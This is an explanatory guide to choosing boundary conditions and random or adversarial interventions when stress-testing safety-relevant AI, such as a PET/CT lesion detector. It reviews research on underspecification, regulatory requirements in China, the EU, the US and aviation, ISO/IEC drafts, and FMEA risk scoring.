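# Choosing boundary conditions for stress tests of safety-relevant AI systems, including adversarial and random interventions

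## What stress tests, boundary conditions and interventions are

A stress test examines how a system behaves under rare, extreme or hostile conditions. Software engineers have run such tests for decades, but the practice is newer and less settled for machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a guide to quality assurance for diagnostic AI, notes that experts disagree on which procedures count as stress testing.

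Testers need a condition to test under and a way to create it. A system's operational domain is the set of conditions under which its developer intends it to work (transport engineers say "operational design domain"). A boundary condition is a value, or a combination of values, at or just beyond the edge of that domain. An intervention is a deliberate change that testers make to an input, a component or the environment. For a medical scanner, an unusually low dose of radioactive tracer might be a boundary condition. Testers could imitate this condition with an intervention, such as adding noise to an ordinary scan until it resembles a low-dose one.

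### A lesion detector for PET/CT scans

PET/CT combines positron emission tomography (PET), which records where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, with computed tomography (CT), which shows the anatomy around it. The most common tracer in cancer care is FDG, a form of sugar. Tumours tend to take up a lot of it, but so do inflamed tissue and several healthy organs, which makes the images hard to read. In *GLOW-FDG* (Fritsak, Rokuss and colleagues, 2026), two radiation oncologists who marked the same melanoma scans reached an agreement of only 0.70, on a scale where 1 means they marked the same lesions.

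*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) describes a simple clinical workflow that includes an AI model. The hospital scans the patient and reconstructs the image, and the model marks suspected tumour lesions on it. A physician or a board of physicians interprets the output before deciding on treatment. The model takes no action on the patient, so it serves as decision support.

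That arrangement lowers the risk without removing it. For a model whose robustness nobody has documented, Mercolli and colleagues assume that a missed lesion could go unnoticed and lead to the wrong treatment. Fritsak and colleagues point out that false detections can also do harm, because they can make a cancer look more widespread than it is, and the patient may then be denied surgery that could have cured it. Because the physician is part of the safeguard, Mercolli and colleagues want the whole clinical process to be robust, not just the software.

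Suppose the developer of such a detector defines its intended operational domain as adults who receive an ordinary dose of FDG and are imaged on scanner models that also supplied the training data.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally test a model by training it on one part of their data and scoring it on the part they held out. If they split the data at random, the held-out scans come from the same distribution as the training scans, and the score estimates the model's average performance on future scans from that distribution. This is a good check for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones.

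Overall accuracy is a poor check on rare conditions. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour in an unusual place such as the bladder. A model that fails on all ten of those scans and handles the rest correctly has an accuracy of 99%. A model that makes ten unrelated errors has the same accuracy, even though it doesn't consistently fail on tumours in unusual places.

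*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) builds on this point, arguing more broadly that an ordinary test score weights every example equally, so common cases dominate it. The score also weights every error equally, although a self-driving car that misclassifies a can on the street has made a much smaller mistake than one that misclassifies a pedestrian. And it usually covers the model in isolation, while some failures appear only when the model works with other components.

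Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider a second dataset that looks more like the place of deployment useful but insufficient, because the result is still an average over a distribution. They recommend that developers also write individual tests for corner cases, as software engineers do, and rank them by the severity of failure. Their position paper offers no experiment, but the point about weighting follows from how an average is calculated.

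### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Another weakness of held-out scores became widely known through *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, in which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked whether models with the same held-out score are interchangeable. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters.

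The copies performed almost identically on ordinary held-out photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the pixelated ones, so nobody could have used it to predict which copies would do better on them.

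D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores. An arbitrary choice then determines which of these models it produces, because the training data do not.

They found the same pattern in a medical system. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), which could by itself produce more variation, but sample size did not appear to explain the gap in a statistical test (p = 0.007).

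The pixelation figure is the most extreme in the study and comes from the harshest of five severity levels. Under a change in brightness, the same 50 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the size of the effect depends on the condition. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) later simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods with a modest seed variation of about 1%. They found that a 1% advantage of one method over another was very likely to be unreliable, however large the test set. They took their estimate of seed variation from small datasets and expect the overall figure to shrink on larger ones, although variation within subgroups of patients may remain substantial.

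A stress-test result therefore applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. If the developer of the lesion detector retrains it, even on identical data, the old results may not hold for the new version.

D'Amour and colleagues also describe three ways to build a stress test, all of which apply to the lesion detector. In a stratified test, the team scores the model separately on subgroups, such as patients with only small lesions. In a shifted test, it collects or creates data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as scans from another scanner. In a contrastive test, it compares the model's outputs on matched versions of one input, for example by running the same scan with and without added noise to check whether the marked lesions change.

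### Two kinds of boundary

People who work on testing use "boundary" in two senses that are easy to confuse.

The first is the edge of the operational domain, which experts set based on the system's purpose and the evidence they have. Published models give an idea of where such an edge might lie. Fritsak and colleagues trained their model on only one tracer, FDG, and had no ultra-low-dose scans in their training or validation data. *A fully automated AI-based method for tumour detection and quantification*, which presents a detector for prostate cancer, lists similar limits: one tracer, one hospital, and too few metastases in the lung or liver to train on. A developer who wanted to sell either model could turn each limitation into a written condition of use.

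The decision boundary, which is different from a boundary condition, is the set of inputs at which a model's output changes from one answer to another. It is a product of training. If the lesion detector gives every small volume of a scan a score between 0 and 1 and marks those above 0.5 (an illustrative threshold), the decision boundary is the set of scans in which some volume scores exactly 0.5. Each scan has millions of values, so nobody can draw this boundary, and testers can only find points on it by probing the model. It also differs from one training run to the next. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates how two models can have the same accuracy but different decision boundaries.

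An input can be near one boundary and far from the other. A routine FDG scan of an adult is well inside the operational domain, but it may contain a faint lesion that scores 0.49, close to the decision boundary. A scan with a different tracer is outside the domain, but the detector might give healthy salivary glands a score of 0.95, far from the decision boundary. (Both scores are illustrative.) Retraining moves the decision boundary but not the edge of the domain. "Boundary condition" always refers to the edge of the domain.

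### Robustness inside and outside the domain

A system is robust if it continues to behave acceptably when conditions vary. Acceptable behaviour usually means giving the right answer when conditions are inside the domain. Outside the domain, it may be unreasonable to expect the right answer, and the system should perhaps abstain or hand the case to a person.

A competition for PET/CT models offers an example of each. *AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* (Dexl, Gatidis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 teams that trained models on 1,014 FDG scans from one hospital in Tübingen. The organisers then tested the models on 200 new scans from five groups of patients. Their main measure was the Dice coefficient, which scores the overlap between the region the model marked and the region experts marked, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

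The median team scored 0.74 on new scans from the same hospital. Even on these scans, the models missed small lesions and lesions with low tracer uptake more often than other lesions. Small and faint lesions are ordinary in cancer, so this is a failure of robustness inside the domain.

The illustrative detector is for adults, so a child's scan lies outside its domain. On scans of children from a hospital in Essen, the median score was 0.32. The children had more lesions with low uptake, and the models often marked tracer in the urinary tract as disease. Dexl and colleagues caution that several things changed at once, including the hospital and the patients, so the drop does not measure the effect of age alone. Results on adult FDG scans from a different hospital, in Munich, were generally good, so a change of hospital did not always harm performance.

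These models date from 2023, and newer ones were trained on more varied data. Fritsak and colleagues trained their model on 1,563 scans of several cancer types and tested it on 185 scans from other institutions. Its average detection score per patient ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 across cancer types, on the same 0-to-1 scale used to compare the two oncologists. It still missed 18 of 88 melanoma lesions.

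Machine-learning researchers often use "domain" for the distribution of the training data, which is why Dexl and colleagues call the Tübingen scans "in-domain". The operational domain depends instead on what the developer promises. If the developer had promised that the lesion detector works for children, a score of 0.32 would be a failure inside the operational domain and a strong reason not to release the detector.

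### Random and adversarial interventions

Testers can select interventions randomly or adversarially. They draw random interventions from a stated probability distribution, without regard to how the system responds. To select an adversarial intervention, they search for a change, within stated limits, that makes the system fail.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give the corresponding measures for an image classifier. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ its correct label. For corruptions $c$, such as blur or noise, which occur with the frequencies in $C$, robustness is an average:

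$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

For adversarial changes $\delta$ whose size stays below a limit $b$, it is a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The limit $b$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows.

A well-known example using a photograph of a panda shows how much the method of selection matters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a way to calculate whether raising or lowering each value in an image would increase the classifier's error. Shifting every value by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the error produces an image that looks unchanged to a person. The classifier labelled the altered panda a gibbon, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

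A random intervention on the same panda uses a coin toss to decide whether to raise or lower each value by the same tiny amount. The budget is identical, but the label is much less likely to change because most of the small shifts cancel out. If a classifier simply added up, say, 10,000 equally important values, the adversarial shifts would all push its score the same way and total 10,000 units. The random shifts would typically total about 100, the square root of 10,000. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the same contrast appears in them. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work which proved that neural networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

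Testers can estimate how often scanner noise makes the lesion detector miss a lesion by adding random noise that matches what real scanners produce, provided they draw enough samples. If they instead search for the faintest change that makes the detector miss a marked lesion, they learn that such a change exists, but not how often a hospital would encounter it.

Random interventions can be severe, as the pixelated photographs show, and an adversarial test does not require a real attacker. Mercolli and colleagues do not expect anyone to attack the clinic's model in their example, but they still consider adversarial examples valuable for assessing the worst case. They also ask for a threat model stating the goals, knowledge and capabilities that the test assumes, without which the worst case is undefined.

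### The steps of the work

A team that has to get a system like this accepted starts with what the regulator or assessor requires. Its experts then look for critical areas, which are parts of the system, its inputs or its use where a failure could cause serious harm. They turn these into boundary scenarios, written test cases that state the boundary conditions, the reason for choosing them and the expected behaviour. Next, the team designs random and adversarial interventions and decides which to include, since it cannot run them all. It sets the pass marks, the results that will count as acceptable, before the first test. After testing, it decides whether to release the system, restrict its use or change it.

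## What regulators and standards require

Regulators usually leave most of the choice of boundary conditions to the developer, but a team needs to know which tests they expect before it chooses. Bank supervisors write the scenarios for the stress tests they impose. No comparable list of rare conditions exists for medical AI, so the developer chooses the conditions, explains the choice and files the results.

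The rules differ in legal force. A law binds everyone it covers. A regulator's guidance describes what its reviewers expect, but an applicant can usually use another approach if it can justify the choice. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory, and a draft standard can still change.

### China's two tests

China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), names both a stress test and an adversarial test in its 2022 guideline for reviewing AI devices. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) breaks that guideline into individual requirements and explains the purpose of each.

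In the stress test, the developer runs the algorithm on rare or special samples of real data to find where it stops generalising. In the adversarial test, the developer creates adversarial samples with data perturbation, generative adversarial networks or other techniques, and measures how robust the algorithm is to them.

NMPA defines stress tests more narrowly than usual, requiring real data. For the lesion detector, real scans with tumours in the bladder would qualify, but an ordinary scan with noise added to imitate a low tracer dose apparently would not, although it might be just as informative.

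The scope of the adversarial test is less clear. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network learns to produce realistic synthetic data while another learns to tell it from real data. "Adversarial" refers to that contest during training. A team could use such a network to produce unusual scans without searching for one that makes the detector fail, and the definition leaves open whether those scans would count, so a team that wants to rely on them should ask the reviewers early.

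According to Liu and Yu, both tests are qualified with "if applicable" and are less stringent than the guideline's other requirements. A related Chinese guideline on the clinical evaluation of AI-assisted detection, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则* (2023), gives an idea of what such a qualification involves. It is guidance, not enforceable regulation, and applicants may use other methods if they justify them in detail. But applicants who consider part of it inapplicable must give reasons and scientific evidence. If reviewers read the 2022 guideline the same way, a team would need a written argument for leaving out the adversarial test.

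The 2023 guideline covers software that, like the lesion detector, flags possible lesions for a physician. It places such software in Class III, China's highest risk class for medical devices.

### What one approved device's public record contains

Liu and Yu also turned the 2022 guideline into a seven-item checklist and applied it to one approved device, a program from the company Yizhun that assists detection in breast ultrasound. They found information on six items. For the seventh, a table tracing each requirement through the design, code, tests and risks, they recorded "not disclosed".

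Reports of stress and adversarial tests belong under the checklist's sixth item, verification and validation. There, Liu and Yu list sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy cases that the software gets right), repeatability, reproducibility and timeliness. They also list an analysis of factors that influence performance, such as the patient's age, the ultrasound equipment, the image resolution and the type of lesion. They don't mention stress or adversarial tests.

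Yizhun may still have run these tests. Liu and Yu had only the review summary that NMPA publishes, which can omit tests the company submitted. An outsider can't tell from the summary whether the device passed a stress test or the company argued that none applied. The study also covers only one device, and its listed affiliations include a research institute of United Imaging, which itself makes medical imaging devices.

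The analysis of influencing factors, which NMPA expects for "black-box" algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly, serves some of the same purpose. It resembles the stratified test that D'Amour and colleagues describe. However, a team that only splits its ordinary test set into subgroups may find few or no rare cases in any of them. A separate collection of rare scans provides those cases.

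NMPA also allows an independent laboratory to test a device on an "assessment dataset" that the manufacturer neither controls nor sees. Liu and Yu say that this testing is voluntary but counts strongly in an applicant's favour. The dataset is designed to compare devices for the same disease fairly, so it may not contain the rare cases that matter most for a particular product.

The Chinese rules on updates have a weakness. A developer that changes its algorithm normally has to submit the device for review again, but one that only adds training data has to do so only if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Because of underspecification, a retrained lesion detector could match its predecessor overall and still do worse on rare cases. A developer that compares only overall scores could classify that update as minor.

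### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law. As adopted, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The lesion detector would normally qualify, since EU device law requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers risk management. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose and were defined before testing. The Act doesn't supply the thresholds or list the conditions to test.

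Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its environment, including human mistakes. Hospitals commonly scale PET values by the patient's body weight. If a technician typed 57 kg instead of 75 kg, for example, every scaled value would be 24% too low, and a faint lesion would look even fainter. A team could reproduce this mistake with a simple intervention and check whether the detector misses lesions or warns the user.

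The same article covers attacks by unauthorised outsiders. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against adversarial examples and against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The article doesn't explicitly require an adversarial test, but without one a provider would struggle to show that its defences work. If the threat model contains no attacker, as in the clinic that Mercolli and colleagues describe, the provider might argue that some of these measures aren't appropriate, but it would still have to show resilience to ordinary errors.

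Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to describe the testing procedures, data and metrics, and to include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

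How directly the Act will apply to medical devices is less certain. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Articles 9 and 15 apply directly to products in Section A. For those in Section B, which includes civil aviation, most of the Act's duties reach developers only through later rules for that sector. The 2024 Act placed medical devices in Section A, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a revision of medical device law. A team planning a submission should check which section applies. Either way, the existing Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably in its intended use and manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single fault.

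The Act also relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. These standards ran late, which was a main reason for postponing the duties. Where no cited standard exists, a developer has to make its own case that its system is "as resilient as possible", and different assessors could reasonably expect different evidence.

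### US and aviation guidance

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out detailed recommendations for AI-enabled devices in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. FDA guidance isn't binding even when final, but manufacturers have good reason to follow what reviewers expect. The draft recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups as well as for the whole intended population. The security threats it lists include data poisoning and model evasion, which uses adversarial inputs.

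The FDA's separate guidance on device cybersecurity recommends fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program malformed or unexpected inputs, often random ones. For a lesion detector, this mostly tests the code that loads the scan file. The detector could reject every corrupted file and still miss a faint lesion in a valid but noisy scan, so fuzz testing can't replace random interventions on the image itself.

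The FDA treats updates differently from NMPA. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The Johner Institute's *regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* notes that the FDA made minor revisions to its guidance on these plans in August 2025. The lesion detector's team could write its stress tests into the plan so that every retrained version has to pass them.

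Device regulators are also trying to align their approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, divides the life of an AI device into eight steps from planning to withdrawal, with a separate step for verification and validation.

Aviation guidance describes rare conditions in more detail. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define the operational design domain through explicit parameters. It distinguishes edge cases, where one parameter has a rare value, from corner cases, where at least two parameters do. In PET/CT, an unusually heavy patient would be an edge case, and one who also received a low tracer dose would be a corner case.

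In a non-binding concept paper, EASA expects applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its domain and robust in adverse conditions, and to identify security threats specific to machine learning. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI.

### International standards for choosing tests

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) say more about how to select tests. Neither is specific to medicine. (Road vehicles have a standard of their own, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any component failing.)

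ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025), is a technical specification that explains how to apply an older series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. It takes a risk-based approach, in which a team first identifies what could go wrong and then picks tests that address those risks. For example, if the team building the lesion detector is worried about missing small lesions, it would plan a stratified test for them.

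ISO/IEC's final draft of the specification includes test types specific to AI models, measures of test coverage and an annex with an example risk assessment. The older series contributes established techniques such as random testing and boundary value analysis, in which testers try values at and around the edges of a permitted range. A separate part of the new series, TS 42119-7, covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

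The other document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), numbered 24029-3, is closer to the problem of boundary conditions. It is a draft dated 8 December 2025 on statistical methods. It uses "perturbation" broadly, for both conditions the system may meet in use and changes testers make on purpose.

In ISO/IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to comply, while "should" marks a recommendation. At the inception stage, when a team first defines the system, it shall document its robustness objectives and the metrics for measuring them. It should then formally describe the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation and justify the description. It shall also define and justify thresholds, although it may wait until the design stage if it needs a baseline measurement first.

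The draft describes two ways to find perturbations. In the top-down method, a team breaks the intended domain into parts. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, might separate weather, lighting and road conditions. In the bottom-up method, the team starts from failures in real data and looks for kinds of perturbation it missed. ISO/IEC recommend the top-down method at inception, when a team has little or no experience of the system in use.

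The draft requires the team to test each perturbation separately whenever possible during verification, and to test meaningful combinations as well. For the lesion detector, an early entry in the test plan might specify tracer doses between 50% and 100% of the ordinary dose (an illustrative range) and justify the range with hospital records. Low dose and high body weight would form a meaningful combination because both make PET images noisier. The draft doesn't define "meaningful", which gives the team a lot of discretion. Ten perturbations produce 45 pairs and 120 triples, so few teams could test them all, and an assessor may well ask why the team chose the ones it did.

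The team also has to document whether each test concerns robustness inside the intended domain or outside it. ISO/IEC illustrate the difference with a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany. Adding background noise tests it inside that domain, while using Austrian German tests it outside. Testing with Austrian German doesn't imply that the product supports Austrian speakers, but users can learn from the results what would happen if Austrian speakers used it. Scans of children could serve the same purpose for the lesion detector.

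Robust behaviour may require an output to stay the same under a perturbation, or allow it to change within a limit. The safeguard can also be organisational. For example, if the detector is supposed to refuse children's scans and pass them to a physician, the team can test how reliably it recognises these scans.

The draft presents random noise and adversarial testing as possible methods, so a team could comply without using either if neither was relevant to its documented objectives. It classes adversarial robustness as a property inside the domain, which fits the altered panda photograph. Testers can measure this property by fixing a perturbation budget and counting how often the model misclassifies the altered inputs.

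According to the draft, statistical testing can sample a wide range of inputs and find counterexamples, but it can't prove that none remain. Some mathematical verification methods can prove this for a precisely defined set of inputs.

The team must record the intended domain, how it obtained its test data and why the data suit the method. It must also record any tool it used to select, generate or alter the data. If engineers move the model to hardware with lower numerical precision after release, they should check that it still meets its thresholds. During operation, the team must regularly collect representative data and test the model against the same thresholds, at intervals that reflect the risk.

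The ISO/IEC draft is not yet a published standard. According to its front page, it may change and may not be referred to as an International Standard. Finland's national standards association closed its consultation on the draft on 6 April 2026 and forwarded the comments. A team can already use the draft's method, but it should cite the dated draft and check for a later edition before filing.

### Requirements by regime

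| Regime and status | Who chooses the conditions | Random tests named? | Adversarial tests named? | Evidence to file or keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 guideline (guidance) | Developer; an independent laboratory if the developer opts for an assessment dataset | Not as a separate test | Yes, "if applicable" | Verification results, analysis of influencing factors, and stress and adversarial test reports if applicable |
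| EU AI Act (binding law, high-risk duties postponed) | Provider, based on foreseeable risks | No | Names adversarial examples as a threat, without prescribing a test | Testing procedures, data, metrics, and signed and dated logs and reports |
| US FDA (non-binding guidance) | Manufacturer | Fuzz testing, for cybersecurity | Names model evasion as a threat | Performance results, including subgroups, and cybersecurity documentation |
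| EASA, 2024 concept paper (non-binding) | Applicant, from the parameters of the operational design domain | Not as a separate requirement | Through the analysis of security threats | Definition of the domain, and results on stability and robustness |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (published, voluntary) | Test team, based on identified risks | Yes, through the older testing series | Red teaming has its own part of the series | Test documentation based on the older series |
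| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft of December 2025) | Developer, from the intended domain and observed failures | Yes, as a possible method | Yes, as a possible method | Domain, objectives, justified thresholds, and origin and suitability of test data |

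## How an expert team finds the critical areas

Most rules let the developer choose the test conditions, so the developer needs to find the critical areas with a method that an assessor can follow and question. Radiotherapy clinics have published analyses of this kind since 2007, and their methods suit a lesion detector. People who know different parts of the system work through the clinical process together, estimate what could go wrong at each step, and check their estimates against the available data.

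### Who should be in the team

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set out the approach for radiotherapy in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016). Huq and colleagues want every profession in the clinic to take part, from physicians and physicists to nurses, IT support and maintenance staff. They cite analyses in which past incidents were traced to flaws in the overall process far more often than to isolated hardware faults or calculation errors.

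The lesion detector's team also needs people who build such systems and people who attack them. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk*, interviewed three employees of a medical device company, a vehicle security expert, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical device regulator. Each worried about different things.

Users know how a hospital works in practice. The device company's research director described an automated screening system that English services had put at two points in a complicated workflow. Its sensitivity and specificity differed between the two points because the process around it had changed, and a developer who tests only the model wouldn't discover the difference.

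Model developers know what the training data contain, and therefore where the model has to extrapolate. Data engineers know what happens to a scan between the scanner and the model. For example, a supplier's software update might change how the scanner smooths its images and make small lesions fainter without anyone in the clinic noticing.

Safety specialists know how to search for hazards systematically, but they depend on the rest of the team for facts. The security expert told Crabtree and colleagues about safety engineers who had to sign off a car's braking system and insisted that the car contained no machine learning, although all of the system's 20 or so sensors used it. Security specialists think about what someone could do on purpose. The same expert pointed out that a person can set off some emergency brakes by shining bright lights at the sensors, without touching the software.

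At least one team member should be independent of development, because developers want their product released and may share the same blind spots. Regulators also care who made a judgement. The research director said that when a new kind of device has no predecessor, the company may gather well-known experts to state the minimum accuracy the device needs. If the regulator accepts that they are the right people and the device reaches that accuracy, the device can go ahead.

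However, a company that picks its own experts could pick lenient ones. The policy expert noted that the body assessing the device can still insist on a clinical investigation. The interviews involved only five people, all partners in one research project, so they describe the strategy but don't show how often it succeeds.

Teams in published analyses often have a narrower range of expertise than this. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses. Physicists took part in 92% of them and physicians in 75%, but outside experts such as engineers and software developers took part in only 38%. Eight teams included only physicists. A third of the teams had a facilitator, who knows the method and guides the others so they don't have to master it.

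### Mapping the process

The team starts by drawing a process map, a diagram of the steps in order. The PET/CT workflow from Mercolli and colleagues, which runs from the scan to the treatment decision, is a very simple example.

A real map needs more detail. If "reconstruct the image" is a single box, the team may overlook the step where software scales the PET values by body weight. But too much detail hides how the steps relate. Huq and colleagues suggest adjusting the level of detail as the work goes on.

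The map should also include the steps before the scan. Mercolli and colleagues leave them out, but Huq and colleagues' list of failures includes forgetting to tell a patient to fast before an FDG scan. A recent meal drives FDG into the muscles, which leaves less for the tumour and makes the tumour harder to see. A patient who has eaten is therefore a possible boundary condition for the detector.

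### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each step on the map and lists the ways it could fail, the causes of each failure and the effects on the patient. It then gives each cause three scores from 1 to 10, for occurrence ($O$), severity ($S$) and lack of detectability ($D$), and multiplies them to get a risk priority number (RPN):

$$\text{RPN} = O \times S \times D$$

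Huq and colleagues tie two of the scores to percentages:

| Score | Occurrence: how often the failure happens | Lack of detectability: share of failures that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | 10% |
| 8 | under 2% | 15% |
| 9 | under 5% | 20% |
| 10 | over 5% | over 20% |

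Severity runs from 1 (no effect) to 10 (catastrophic). The scores in between are described in terms of wrong radiation doses, so a team working on a lesion detector has to write its own descriptions. Huq and colleagues also advise scoring the process as if it had no checks, because a team that assumes its existing checks work may never notice that one of them is useless.

Mercolli and colleagues scored their PET/CT process as follows:

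| Failure | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| | Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| | Poor reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
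| | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| | Miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong treatment | Faulty prescription | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| | Faulty application | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The highest number, 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, is for a model with undocumented robustness. Its occurrence score of 3 is valid only if nobody attacks the model and the input data is of the expected kind. If the threat model includes an attacker, a score based on ordinary frequency no longer makes sense, because an attacker can cause the same failure repeatedly.

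Even without an attacker, an occurrence score of 3 seems low. On Huq and colleagues' scale, that means 0.05%, or one case in 2,000. The model that Fritsak and colleagues tested missed about 20% of melanoma lesions. That figure counts lesions, not patients, and some missed lesions wouldn't change the treatment. But if the detector caused a serious error in just over 5% of cases, its occurrence score would be 10 and its RPN 800.

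Improper input scores only 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, because Mercolli and colleagues trust the hospital to send the right kind of data and expect physicians to recognise most of the resulting errors. Many boundary conditions would fall under this heading, so a team that copied the table could easily neglect them. Some of these errors may also be hard to recognise, because a detector given an unsuitable scan may miss a faint lesion and produce output that looks like a healthy patient's.

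The team repeats the scoring after adding safeguards. Suppose a second physician reads every scan without seeing the detector's marks, and the team lowers the detectability score for a non-robust model from 10 to 4. The RPN would then fall to 3 × 8 × 4 = 96, just below 100, the most common fixed threshold for "high risk" in the studies Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed.

A drop from 10 to 4 is a much bigger claim than it appears, because a score of 4 means only 1% of failures get past the check. To support this with 95% confidence, the team would need to test the second physician on about 300 of the detector's failures, and the physician would have to catch every one.

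The team should also write down its definitions. Mercolli and colleagues describe a detectability score of 10 as meaning that people detect the failure in at most 20% of cases. On the original scale, a failure scores 10 if it goes undetected in more than 20% of cases. A failure that physicians catch half the time therefore scores 10 on the original scale, but not under Mercolli and colleagues' description.

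### Problems with multiplying the scores

Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5. Huq and colleagues also describe their scales as closer to logarithmic than linear, so a one-point increase can raise the risk a little or a lot.

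As a result, the RPN can rank failures in the wrong order. Take two illustrative failures with a severity of 8:

- The first has an occurrence score of 5 and a detectability score of 5. It happens in under 0.2% of cases and 2% of those go undetected, so it reaches fewer than 4 patients in 100,000. Its RPN is 200.
- The second has an occurrence score of 10 and a detectability score of 2. It happens in over 5% of cases and 0.2% of those go undetected, so it reaches more than 10 patients in 100,000. Its RPN is only 160.

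Multiplying the scores can also hide severe failures. In the PET/CT table, miscommunication about treatment has the highest possible severity but an RPN of just 20.

Huq and colleagues deal with this by sorting the list twice, once by RPN and once by severity. They mark roughly the top 20–25% by RPN and everything with a high severity, using 8 as the cut-off. In the PET/CT table, the severity rule would mark miscommunication, but it would also mark eight of the twelve rows, which doesn't help much with setting priorities.

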